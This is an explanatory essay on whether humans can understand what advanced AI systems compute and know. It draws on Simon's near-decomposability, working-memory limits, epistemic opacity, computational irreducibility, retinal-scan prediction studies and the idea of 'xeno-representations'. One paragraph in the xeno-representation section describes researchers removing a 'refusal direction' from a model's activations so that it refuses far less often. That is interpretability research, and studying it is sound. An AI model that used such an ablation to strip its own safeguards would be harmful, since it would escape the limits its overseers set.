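# Whether people can understand what advanced AI systems understand

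## What it means to understand something by breaking it into parts

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that computer checks found no error in it. But in late November nobody could yet follow the whole argument, and Rubinstein's 265-page guide for human readers still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

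Researchers in several fields study whether people can understand AI systems that reach their results by combining very many quantities at once. Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model computes and why it gives the outputs it does. Philosophers of science ask what counts as understanding, and psychologists measure how much a person can hold in mind. These researchers often misunderstand one another because they mean different things by "understand", so the term has to be defined first.

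In the sense used here, a person understands something if she can name its parts, explain how they produce what the whole does, and predict what would change if one part changed. An examiner can test all three abilities. Prediction is the best test, because she could have memorized the parts and the explanation but not the answers to new questions. The philosopher James Woodward based his account of explanation in *Making Things Happen* (2003) on questions about what would happen if something were different. This kind of understanding comes in degrees, and someone can understand a car's engine but not its gearbox.

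Ordinary forecasting is a weaker achievement. The physicist Amar Vutha gives the example of Ptolemy's circles within circles, which people used for more than a millennium to predict the planets' positions rather well, with no idea why the method worked (Vutha, in *Could machine learning mean the end of understanding in science?*). A follower of Ptolemy could predict where Mars would be next spring, but not what it would do if the Sun had half its mass or if there were another planet nearby. Astronomers can work out both with Newton's law, which they also used to find planets that nobody had seen. Vutha defines understanding a little differently, as reducing a phenomenon to a few simple principles. That seems too generous, because physicists have long had the equations of fluid flow and still often need a large simulation to learn what a small change will do to a turbulent stream.

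### Decomposition

The usual way to pass the test is decomposition, which means explaining a whole by identifying its parts, what each does, and how they combine. A pendulum clock is an easy example. A falling weight pulls on a train of gears. An escapement, a toothed wheel with a rocking catch, holds the train back and lets it advance a little with each swing of the pendulum. The gears convert this regular movement into one revolution an hour for the minute hand and one every twelve hours for the hour hand. Someone who knows this much can answer questions about clocks she has never seen. If the pendulum grows one per cent longer, each swing takes about half a per cent longer, because the time of a swing is proportional to the square root of the length, and the clock loses about seven minutes a day. She can also work out that the hour hand will still keep time if the minute hand falls off.

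The clock is easy to understand because each part acts directly on only one or two others. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, who worked across economics, psychology and computer science, asked how much of the world is like that. He described a complex system as, roughly, a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way, so that even someone who knows every part and every law has trouble working out what the whole will do. He observed that many such systems are hierarchies, with subsystems inside subsystems. For example, cells make up tissues, which make up organs. In many hierarchies, parts interact strongly within their own subsystem and only weakly with parts of other subsystems. Simon called these hierarchies "nearly decomposable".

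His example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators but imperfect ones, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. Write Tᵢ for the temperature of cubicle i and rᵢⱼ for the rate at which heat flows between cubicles i and j per degree of difference. For cubicles of equal size, and leaving out a constant, the temperatures obey

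dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

The coefficient rᵢⱼ is large for neighbouring cubicles in the same room, small for neighbouring cubicles separated by a room wall, and zero for cubicles that do not touch. Within hours, each room settles at its own temperature, almost independently of the other rooms. Over the following days, the rooms slowly converge, and only the average temperature of each room matters. In a building of ten rooms with twenty cubicles each, this slow phase can be described with ten numbers instead of two hundred.

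This is why a scientist can treat a complicated object as if it were simple. A chemist studying how two large molecules interact can generally ignore how each nucleus in one acts on each nucleus in the other, for the same reason that the heating engineer can ignore the cubicles.

Why should nature be so obliging? Simon's answer is a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who build equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts and whose customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten larger units, so a telephone call costs him only the unit in his hands. Let the chance of a call be one in a hundred for each part added. Tempus then gets through a whole watch without a call with probability 0.99^1000, or about 44 times in a million, while Hora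 gets through a unit nine times in ten. Hora has to complete 111 units per watch, but he loses about five parts' worth of work per call where Tempus loses about a hundred. Putting the ratios together,

(1/111) × (100/5) × (0.99^10 / 0.99^1000) ≈ 4,000

so Tempus needs some four thousand times as long. Simon did not want anyone to take the figure seriously for biology. He did take the lesson seriously: complex things that grow out of stable intermediate pieces arise far sooner than those that do not, so most of the complex things we meet should be hierarchies.

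Simon pointed out some of the argument's limits himself. He wrote that vanishingly few of all imaginable systems are nearly decomposable. In economies, most prices depend on a few others, but household consumption has strong links to almost everything. *Simon on complexity* (2013), an essay about social systems, goes further, calling his picture "significantly incomplete" beside later work on complex adaptive systems. Simon also considered another explanation for why people see so much hierarchy. Complex systems without it, if they exist, "may to a considerable extent escape our observation and our understanding", because following them would take more memory and computation than people have. He did not settle whether people understand the world because it is hierarchic or whether it looks hierarchic because they miss the rest, though he thought the first was at least half the truth.

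### How much a person can hold in mind

Working memory holds the few things a person can keep available while thinking about them. George Miller's 1956 paper put its capacity at about seven items. Nelson Cowan's review *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) lowered the estimate to about four when people can't rehearse or group the items.

Grouping, which psychologists call chunking, is the first way around the limit on working memory. The digits 194519691989 are twelve items to someone who reads them one by one, but three to someone who sees the years 1945, 1969 and 1989. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) trained a student for more than 230 hours to recall digits read out to him. He was a keen runner and coded the digits as race times, and his span rose from 7 digits to 79. When the experimenters switched to consonants, it dropped back to about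 six. He had learned chunks for digits that didn't help him with consonants, and his working memory had not grown.

Notation lets people keep on paper some of what they would otherwise have to hold in their heads. Simon prints a square of 64 letters and then describes it completely in 35 symbols by naming each block that recurs. Galileo's figures for the speed of a ball on a slope, 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, can be reduced to the rule "start at 1 and keep adding 2". Division of labour also reduces how much each person has to understand. No single engineer understands a whole airliner, but the one who designs the engine mount needs only a handful of numbers from the one who designs the wing.

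Each of these devices works only on some kinds of material. Chunks and notation exploit repetition, and Simon remarks that a structure without any repetition is already its own simplest description. Division of labour needs parts with few links between them, since otherwise each engineer would have to know what all the others know. So the limit of four items prevents people from understanding something only when nobody can regroup it, abbreviate it or divide it among several people.

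### What a neural network is

Most current AI models are neural networks, which are very long calculations containing adjustable numbers. The input, such as a photograph or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers and passes through layers of simple units. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. With inputs 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 4, the unit's output is 1 − 3 + 4 = 2. Few steps in a network are harder than this, but there are a great many of them.

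A program sets the network's weights. Engineers start from random values and run examples through the network. The program measures how far each output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples.

A trained network has weights, which stay fixed after training, and activations, which are the outputs of its units and change with each input. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion weights and carried a list of 12,288 activations for each word or word fragment through 96 layers. Such lists are high-dimensional, which means that describing them takes many quantities, all varying at once. A representation is a pattern of activations that stands for something in the input or the task. A feature is one component of a representation that researchers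 can isolate and, ideally, give a meaning.

Anyone who has the file of weights can read every number in it and repeat the calculation exactly, but they would still fail all three parts of the test. The units are the obvious candidates for parts, but many of them have no single job, partly because networks store more features than they have units (researchers call this superposition). The available account of how the parts produce the result is the arithmetic itself, and a person who did one multiplication a second without sleeping would need about 5,500 years to do GPT-3's calculation for one word fragment.

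Interactions between parts interfere most with prediction. Simon describes a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A burglar working blind must expect to try half of the 100^10 combinations, or about fifty billion billion tries. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, he can solve the dials separately in about five hundred tries. A person who alters one weight of a network and watches the output is looking for similar feedback, but the effect of that weight depends on the input and on many other weights. She can run the altered network to find out what happens, but each experiment answers only one question, whereas understanding would have let her predict the answer. How often a trained network gives separate feedback about its parts, to someone who knows where to look, is an empirical question. The watchmaker argument gives little guidance, since training adjusts all the weights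 together and does not obviously need stable sub-assemblies.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, called this condition *epistemic opacity*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements of it that are relevant to what it lets her know. He later called a process *essentially* opaque to her if, given the kind of creature she is, she could not know them all. A network can be opaque even to someone who has all its weights, because the relevant elements include how the weights work together to make the answer right or wrong. Opacity that is not essential can lift, sometimes quickly. The Riemann proof had about 17 million lines when it appeared, and Rubinstein records that five days later there was a version of about 76,000. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how much of its opacity is essential.

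### Three things a person may fail to follow

People who say that nobody understands an AI system may be talking about any of three things. One is the model's internal computation, which is how it gets from input to output through its weights and activations. The interpretability gap is the difference between what a model computes and how much of that computation people can explain.

Another thing to understand is the knowledge about the world that a model gains in training. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks, and its database contains predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) cites it as the most prominent of the deep networks that often predict accurately without the explicit theories scientists have traditionally favoured. The regularities that connect sequence with shape are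 somewhere in its weights, but a biologist who looks up a protein's shape doesn't learn what they are.

The remaining object is the reasoning that a model writes down. This may be a chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working towards an answer, or a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean so that a small program can check every step. Like any text, either can be too long for a reader to follow or rely on ideas she does not know.

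Understanding one of these objects does not bring understanding of the others. Children learn long division from teachers whose brains nobody has mapped, so people can pass on knowledge without anyone understanding the computation behind it. Conversely, someone with a complete wiring diagram of a grandmaster's brain would not learn to play chess from it, and a full account of AlphaFold's arithmetic might leave a biologist able to reproduce the calculations but no better able to explain why proteins fold. A clear chain of thought can still misdescribe the computation that produced the answer. And someone who mastered the Riemann proof would know why the hypothesis is true without knowing anything about how Claude found its part of the argument. Progress on one object may well help with another, but researchers have to show that it does in each case.

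The main answers to the question divide partly along these lines. The most pessimistic is that people will fail to understand, either because some results depend on too many quantities interacting at once or because models use machine-unique concepts, which are distinctions people have no concept for yet. King expects AI scientists to be able to investigate systems "too complicated for unaided human science", which leaves open how much of the findings people could understand. Many interpretability researchers reply that models can be taken apart, because a network that looks tangled when described unit by unit may be nearly decomposable once someone finds the right parts. Others think people can be taught what a model knows, whether or not anyone untangles its insides. The last answer is that people may rely on a result once a procedure they trust has confirmed it, even if nobody understands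 the reasons for it.

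## The view that some AI analysis has too many interacting parts to follow

The most pessimistic answer is that some results depend on so many quantities at once that no person could grasp an explanation of them. A version of this can be proved in mathematics. Suppose a computer could use the length of any provable statement to calculate a limit on the length of its shortest proof. It could then decide whether any statement is provable by checking every possible proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can decide this for every statement, so some fairly short statements have only enormously long proofs.

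Counting gives a similar result for rules about the world. Suppose whether a patient falls ill depends on twenty yes-or-no facts about her. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations of facts, and a rule has to assign "ill" or "well" to each one, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible rules. A page of 3,000 characters, at eight bits each, can hold only 2^24,000 different texts, so almost none of the possible rules would fit on a page in any notation.

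We can learn little from either argument about the rules that nature follows or that AI models learn, because those rules are hardly a random sample of all possible rules, so the pessimist needs evidence about real cases.

### Laws and particulars

David Weinberger, a former philosophy professor who writes about technology at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks machine learning supplies this evidence. Weinberger (2025) argues that people can think in only a few dimensions before a problem gets too complex for them, while machine learning can handle a vast number of variables and keep the particulars that general laws leave out.

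He had given his reasons more fully in a 2021 essay for the online magazine Aeon. In an ordinary program that reads handwritten numbers, a programmer defines a 1 as an upright line and an 8 as a small circle on top of a larger one. Such a program struggles with real handwriting. A machine learning model instead uses statistical relationships among the pixels, learned from thousands of labelled examples.

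The model generalises, since otherwise it would fail on new handwriting. But people may not be able to state its generalisations, and usually the only way to apply them is to run the model. Weinberger imagines a generalisation in which a pattern of veins in the retina predicts arthritis, but only if fifty other factors in the patient's record have particular values, which vary with one another. He compares this to asking how a car came through a pile-up undamaged, where so many conditions had to hold that the answer doesn't help with the next pile-up.

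Because such models work, Weinberger infers that the complexity lies in the world they model, which he calls "the real black box". He accepts that there are laws of nature but thinks they explain less than people suppose. Applying the laws of motion exactly to a falling coin, for example, would require accounting for passing pigeons and the pull of distant stars. The economics writer Noah Smith takes a similar view in Noahpinion's *A conversation with Claude*. He argues that human science works by compressing nature into formulas, and that some useful patterns may not be compressible. His example is language, which AI models now use although nobody has managed to write down simple laws for it.

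Weinberger's argument in *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023) is weakest where he infers from a model's complexity that the world is complex. A network that has learned to add two numbers may have thousands of weights, but addition is still simple. Weinberger accepts that something can be inexplicable simply because nobody has found the explanation yet, and he claims only that a model's complexity sometimes reflects the world's. So someone has to check each case, and other researchers' results make it possible to check his main medical example.

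### The retinal scans

Weinberger writes that researchers in 2022 ran a small set of retinal scans through an AI system and found that it could predict heart attacks "amazingly accurately", often better than other tests. He says nobody had told the system to look for anything specific about the causes of heart attacks, and nobody knows exactly why it works. He doesn't name the study, but it is most likely *Predicting Myocardial Infarction through Retinal Scans and Minimal Personal Information* (Diaz-Pinto, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022).

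These researchers did choose in advance what their system would estimate. Earlier clinical work had linked the blood vessels of the retina to the condition of the heart. They used data from 5,663 people in UK Biobank, a large British health database, who had both a retinal photograph and a heart MRI. They trained networks to estimate two quantities from the photograph and some personal data: the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber and its volume when full. They then put these estimates and the personal data into a logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, to predict later heart attacks in other people. They included the intermediate step of estimating the two quantities partly because it made the predictions easier to explain.

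Predictions from personal data alone, such as age and blood pressure, were right 66% of the time. Adding the two heart estimates raised this to 74%. But Diaz-Pinto and colleagues tested on equal numbers of people who did and didn't go on to have a heart attack, 992 of each. At the same error rates, about one in 29 of the people flagged in the full group of 71,515 would have had a heart attack, compared with one in 72 of the whole group. In a second group, from a study of eye disease, accuracy was 59%, or 68% once the researchers left out everyone with macular degeneration. They described the method as comparable to established risk scores, with the advantage that an optician could use it.

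*Artificial intelligence-enabled retinal vasculometry for prediction of circulatory mortality* (Rudnicka, Welikala and colleagues, 2022) bears more directly on whether the explanation has to be long. The researchers used software to measure the width, area and twistiness of the retina's small arteries and veins, then combined a few of these measurements with age, smoking and medical history. They compared this method with the Framingham score, a long-established formula that uses blood pressure and, for heart attacks, cholesterol. They scored each method by how often it ranked a person who had a stroke or heart attack above one who did not, so guessing would score 0.5. For strokes the two did about equally well. The vessel method scored 0.73 in men and 0.75 in women, and Framingham scored 0.74 in both. For heart attacks the vessel method did somewhat worse, scoring 0.68 in men and 0.71 in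 women, compared with 0.71 and 0.76 for Framingham.

So a few quantities that already have names seem to account for much of what the retina reveals about circulation. *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, a review, attributes the link to the damage that arterial disease does to small vessels throughout the body. Weinberger may still be right about some of what those quantities leave unexplained. In *Deep-learning prediction of cardiovascular outcomes from routine retinal images*, which covers people with type 2 diabetes, a network's estimate performed about as well as a clinical risk score and also carried information that neither clinical nor genetic risk supplied. That information might have a short explanation or a very long one, but the retinal example gives little support to the idea that fifty interlocking factors are involved.

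### When the parts affect one another

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, locate the complexity in the model, whereas Weinberger locates it in the world. In this essay for AI Frontiers, they attack mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network by finding which neurons and circuits do which job. They class today's models as complex systems, in roughly Simon's sense, and stress that such systems have emergent properties, which a small collection of the same components lacks. That is why meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules.

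Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that people are not much better at explaining themselves. A driver who picks one parking space over the next often can't say why, because too many small influences went into the choice. They also argue that a large model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person could hold in mind would be about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

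Size alone doesn't make something hard to understand, though. An old telephone directory can't be summarized briefly, because names don't predict numbers, but anyone can use it and say exactly what would change if one entry changed. Some of a language model's terabytes presumably hold facts like this, such as the capital of Mongolia. The argument from size works only if the entries also affect one another.

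Engineers who study accidents have spelled out when such effects matter. Analyzing a system by breaking it into parts assumes that separating the parts doesn't distort what they do. *Safety III* (Leveson, 2020) lists what this means: each part operates independently and behaves the same alone as in the whole, there are no feedback loops or nonlinear interactions, and it is enough to look at interactions two at a time. Lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare give much the same list.

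A neural network violates these assumptions because the effect of one weight depends on the input and on many other weights. A language model also has a feedback loop, since each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next word.

A pendulum clock also violates Leveson's assumptions, since the pendulum releases the escapement, which in turn pushes the pendulum to keep it swinging. People still understand clocks because this loop has only two parts. A system that violates the assumptions may still be nearly decomposable if its strong interactions stay inside small groups of parts.

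Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend that researchers study models from the top down, rather than concluding that models are beyond understanding. They favour representation engineering, which treats patterns of activity across many neurons as the basic units and strengthens or suppresses them. As evidence that single components matter less than their organisation, they note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. This also counts against the pessimistic view, because a system that hardly changes when it loses a layer can't depend delicately on every interaction among its parts.

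### Processes without a shortcut

Horgan's *The End of Insight* traces a gloomier forecast, first made by the mathematician Steven Strogatz in 2006, through its later versions. Strogatz wrote that with computer proofs, mathematicians can establish what is true but are less and less able to see why. He expected the same to happen in physics, and later in biology and the social sciences. In 2018, impressed by the chess program AlphaZero, he conceded that machines able to explain themselves might bring a new era of insight, but he thought it would be brief. He expected the machines to get too far ahead eventually, and people to become "spectators, gaping in wonder and confusion".

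The Riemann proof, as it first appeared, is close to what Strogatz had in mind. His forecast is hard to test in general because he gave no measure of insight. The blog Perceiving Wholes (2006) quotes a passage in which he also predicted that science would become a new source of authoritarianism. The blogger asked in reply what insight is and whether computers really threaten it.

One of Strogatz's examples was Stephen Wolfram's work on cellular automata, very simple programs whose behaviour can be so hard to understand that the best anyone can do is run them and watch. Strogatz wrote that "observation replaces insight", in a passage reproduced on the blog tychoish. Wolfram's best-known case is rule 30. It starts with a row of cells that are all white except for a black one in the middle, and it produces each new row from the one above. A cell turns black if exactly one of two things was true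 in the row above: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. The rule is simple enough for a child to apply, yet the middle column runs black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no obvious pattern.

Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls such behaviour computationally irreducible, meaning that predicting what a process will do takes about as much computation as the process itself. He thinks irreducibility is everywhere. His reason is an unproven hypothesis that most processes that aren't obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations, so none can systematically predict another with less computation. He adds that every irreducible process contains pockets of reducibility, which are aspects that someone can predict with limited effort, and that science has mostly worked within these pockets.

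Wolfram also tested whether a neural network could do better. He trained one with about 800,000 weights on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton whose behaviour was simple in some places and complicated in others. He gave the network the first half of each run, and it had to predict the rest. It did well where the behaviour was simple. Where the behaviour was complicated, it was often roughly right but missed the details, and small errors grew.

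Irreducibility therefore limits AI models as well as people, which makes it a poor argument for a gap between them. No model can predict the outcome of an irreducible process with much less work than the process itself takes. If a model does predict an outcome with that little work, the process has a shortcut, and the only remaining question is whether the shortcut is small enough for a person to understand. AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's shape without simulating how the atoms move. Its shortcut takes up tens of millions of weights, and nobody knows how much smaller it could be.

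### Ten thousand inputs

A worked example makes it easier to see what "small enough" depends on. Suppose a model makes a prediction y by multiplying each of 10,000 inputs by a weight and adding up the results:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

The inputs are independent and standardised, so each has an average of zero and a variance of one. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. Because the inputs are independent, the variance of y is the sum of the squared weights. If a person can keep track of seven inputs, Miller's estimate for working memory, the most she can explain is the share due to the seven largest weights:

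(w₁² + … + w₇²) / (w₁² + … + w₁₀₀₀₀²)

If all the weights are equal, this fraction is 7/10,000, or 0.07%. If the weights fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, it is 1.512/1.645, or about 92%. With Cowan's lower estimate of four inputs, it is still 87%.

Even with equal weights, y is easier to understand than the 0.07% figure suggests, because anyone who knows the average of the inputs can work out y exactly, which they could not do from seven of the original inputs. It is hard to understand when no weight dominates and the weights follow no pattern, for instance if each is +1 or −1 at random. Then y has no short formula, although she can still look up what any single input does, as in the telephone directory.

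This last resort is unavailable when inputs interact. If the product of two inputs can also affect y, the effect of changing one input may depend on the other 9,999. There are 10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000 pairs and about 167 billion triples. But a few interactions can also dominate. If the pair i, j has weight 1/(i × j), the 21 pairs among the first seven inputs account for about 74% of the variance from all pairs.

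Whether a person can follow a prediction depends on how the inputs' effects are distributed and whether those effects follow a pattern the person can state, not only on the number of inputs. Real inputs are also rarely independent. Neighbouring pixels in a retinal photograph have nearly the same colour, so the photograph contains far fewer independent quantities than pixels.

### Telling the cases apart

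Gases are the classic example of systems with many parts and a short explanation. A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, and its pressure depends, to a good approximation, only on its volume, its temperature and the number of molecules. As in the example with equal weights, the molecules are nearly interchangeable, and pressure is a property of all of them together, so their individual differences average out. Swapping two of a network's weights, however, generally changes its output. Physicists have shown that people can understand some systems with vast numbers of parts, but the same approach would work on a network only if it resembled a gas in other ways.

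An incomplete explanation can also serve its purpose. Weinberger himself writes that an explanation has to be accurate enough only for the task that motivates it, and someone timing a coin's fall with a stopwatch doesn't need to know about the distant stars. How much accuracy is enough depends on how much harm mistakes would do. Suppose that the model with weights 1/i answers yes when y is positive and no otherwise, and that its inputs follow a bell curve. Someone who knew only the top seven inputs could explain 92% of the variance in y but would still predict the wrong answer about 9% of the time. Hendrycks and Hiscott have this worry about edge cases, the unusual situations that no simple rule covers. A compressed explanation tends to leave these cases out, even though they are often the dangerous ones.

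Failing to find a short explanation doesn't prove that there is none. The digits of π look random, but a program of a few lines can print them. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov measured the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and no general procedure can calculate that length. People can show that something is compressible by producing a short description, but they can almost never prove that it isn't. The first version of the Riemann proof was more than two hundred times as long as it needed to be. Unlike the pessimist, Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. The pessimist can still say, correctly, that a short explanation nobody ever finds is useless, but that is a claim about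 how hard people have looked.

Researchers could still sort the cases provisionally by measuring how accuracy grows with the length of the explanation. They would explain a model's behaviour with one part, then two, four, eight and so on. At each length, they would test how well someone who has only the explanation predicts the model's output in new cases, including cases where the researchers have changed an input. They would score rare cases separately. If a handful of parts is enough for that person to predict the output closely, the behaviour is compressible. If the person is still mostly guessing after hundreds of parts, the behaviour is incompressible in terms of those parts, and the researchers should try others. Different parts may reveal a pattern, much as a cloud of points that Wolfram shows looks random until he turns it to the right angle.

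A study of retinal photographs from 3,000 people in Qatar comes close to this kind of test. In *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020) trained a network that explained 54% of the variance in testosterone levels, but they suspected that it was simply distinguishing men from women. A linear formula that used only age and sex did better than the network. Networks explained only 3% of the variance when trained on women alone and 4% when trained on men alone, but still explained 48% when trained on a random half of the data. For blood pressure, however, the network beat the formula, and it still explained 44% of the variance in systolic pressure among women and 19% among men.

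Gerrits and colleagues compared the short formula with people's measured testosterone, not with the network's output, so they did not directly test how well it predicts that output. Still, sex explains most of the network's success with testosterone, while its success with blood pressure has no explanation that short. A full explanation of the testosterone result would also have to include how the network could tell a man's retina from a woman's, which it did with 93% accuracy.

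## The view that models use concepts people do not have

A distinction can be simple for a model and still match no idea that people have, because how simple a concept is depends partly on which other concepts one already has. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented colour word "grue" illustrates this. In one version, something is "grue" if someone examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. It is "bleen" if the colours are the other way round. English speakers find "green" simple and "grue" clumsy, but someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" clumsy, since they would have to define it as "grue if someone examines it before 2100, and bleen otherwise".

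A result may be hard to explain briefly in familiar terms because it depends on too many interacting parts or because people lack a concept. No vocabulary will shorten the explanation if there are too many parts, but learning a missing concept will. A network may hold such a concept as a single weighted sum of activations, which a unit in the next layer can compute in one step.

People can quickly learn some concepts they lack, as English speakers can with "grue". Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish concepts that people could learn with effort or a good explanation, as grandmasters learned some chess ideas from AlphaZero, from "alien concepts", which effectively cannot be translated into human terms. They conjecture that few or no alien concepts are vital to what models do, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. If it is false, they write, interpretability as a whole may be fundamentally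 flawed.

### Finding a representation without knowing its meaning

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. It calls these *xeno-representations* and defines them as the distinctions a model uses that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts.

The main idea behind this view is to separate two tasks that interpretability researchers usually do together. Identification means locating a representation, measuring when it is active and changing it with repeatable effects. Interpretation means saying what it stands for. Researchers have done both for refusal. They found a direction in a model's activations (a particular weighted sum of them) that is associated with refusing requests. Removing it made the model refuse far less often, and adding it made the model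 refuse more. They could name the direction because they already knew what refusal was. If a direction matched nothing people recognise, researchers could still locate it, measure it and change it, but they could not say what it stands for.

Pierucci and colleagues therefore propose to start from the model and leave meaning until last. Researchers would look for a structure that recurs across many prompts and datasets, and then intervene on it. Let Z be a measure of the candidate and Y some feature of the output. The candidate plays a part in the computation if pushing Z up by an amount δ changes the probabilities of Y:

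P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here "do" means that the researchers set the value themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They would also try replacing Z with a reference value, which they would have to justify, because zero does not always mean that a representation is absent. Almost any large disturbance changes a model's output, so they would compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size. A search through thousands of candidates will turn up some striking coincidences, so they would keep the procedure unchanged and repeat it on new data. Y can be something that means nothing to people, such as the chance that the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter a.

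They would try to interpret the candidate only after that. It becomes a possible xeno-representation if its measured behaviour stays the same but every label for it is weak or unstable. They could still map its surroundings, for instance by finding which other representations lie close to it.

Pierucci and colleagues report no experiments, and their examples of xeno-representations are hypothetical. One is a "latent attractor", which draws unrelated inputs towards the same region of activation space for no known reason. Another is the halfway point between a model's representations of love and of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They accept that the existence of such a point doesn't make it interesting, since any two lists of numbers have an average. Their closest example to a real case is smell. Other researchers have trained a network to place molecules on a map of odours, and the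 map also predicts how the receptors and nerves of distantly related animals respond. English has few words for the directions on such a map.

The interpretation step is the weakest part of the test, because labels also fail when nobody has thought of the right one or when the candidate is a mixture of familiar concepts. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah and his colleagues described a unit in an image network that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. That unit could pass the first two steps, and no single label would fit it, but people already have both concepts. So researchers would also have to show that a candidate cannot be split into familiar concepts.

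Interpretability researchers may keep finding familiar concepts only because they look for them. Pierucci and colleagues point out that most methods start from a human label, and that researchers usually judge the others by whether people can label the results. Natural language autoencoders and work on J-space cannot fully correct for this, because both concern what a model could put into words. The findings show that models have many human concepts, but they provide little evidence about what other concepts models have.

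A xeno-representation might also stop being one once people have studied it thoroughly. Electron spin was once foreign in a similar way. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field and saw the beam split in two, which no existing idea explained properly. Picturing the electron as a tiny rotating ball turned out to be wrong, because the ball's surface would have to move faster than light. Physicists learned what spin does, how to measure it and how to flip it, and they now use the concept with ease. Someone who could say when a model's strange representation is active, what it does and what would follow from changing it would likewise have most of what they need to understand it. Pierucci and colleagues hope that researchers will, in at least some cases, get from locating a representation to understanding it.

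### The argument from counting descriptions

Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions between a model's internal states than people could ever describe. The model's internal state at one point in a calculation is a list of numbers, z = (z₁, …, zₘ). They define a property as any set of states. For example, "the refusal direction is above 3" picks out the set of all states in which that is true.

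Every description, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, is a finite string of symbols. Someone could list all such strings in order of length, with strings of equal length in alphabetical order. Every string has a numbered place on this endless list, so mathematicians call the strings countable. Each string describes at most one property, so the describable properties are countable too and can be labelled P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on.

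If the activations can take any value on a continuous scale, there are infinitely many states, so we can choose an endless sequence of different ones, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Let P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on be the properties that finite strings can describe. We can then define a new property D that includes each state sₙ exactly when Pₙ does not. D differs from every Pₙ on at least the state sₙ, so no string describes it. Georg Cantor used this argument to prove that a set always has more subsets than members. There are uncountably many properties and only countably many have descriptions, so uncountably many do not. In this sense, almost all properties have no description.

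The proof is sound, but it applies to any physical system that scientists describe with continuous quantities. For example, the state of a pendulum is an angle and a speed, and most sets of such pairs have no description either. People still understand pendulums very well, because a pendulum's motion doesn't depend on any of those sets.

A real network also has only finitely many states, as Pierucci and colleagues concede, because a computer stores each activation with a fixed number of bits. With N states there are 2^N properties, and a person could in principle describe each property by listing the states that have it. The paper's abstract claims to show that the distinctions possible in a language model outnumber finite human descriptions, which is therefore too strong for a real model. Most of the descriptions would still be far too long to write down, since N is 2^196,608 for one of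 GPT-3's lists of 12,288 activations at 16 bits each. But like the count of possible rules for predicting illness, the number of possible properties is little evidence about which ones a trained model actually uses.

If a model uses a distinction, that distinction must affect its later calculation, which the weights determine. The weights fit in a file, so someone can always describe the distinction by supplying the file and saying which later result to look at. Any network that people could store on a computer can therefore use only properties that have finite descriptions. A person may still be unable to read the file, but not because there are uncountably many properties.

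Pierucci and colleagues call it an empirical question whether the representations that trained models actually use lie outside human concepts, and they do not base their argument on the proof.

### Whether better models have stranger concepts

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger reported Olah's conjecture about when models would use concepts people do not have. Olah drew a curve of how interpretable models are as they get stronger. In this picture, very simple models, such as a weighted sum of a few inputs, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Interpretability then rises as models acquire crisp concepts like those people use. Olah expected it to fall again once models passed roughly human ability and used concepts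 that were still crisp but increasingly alien.

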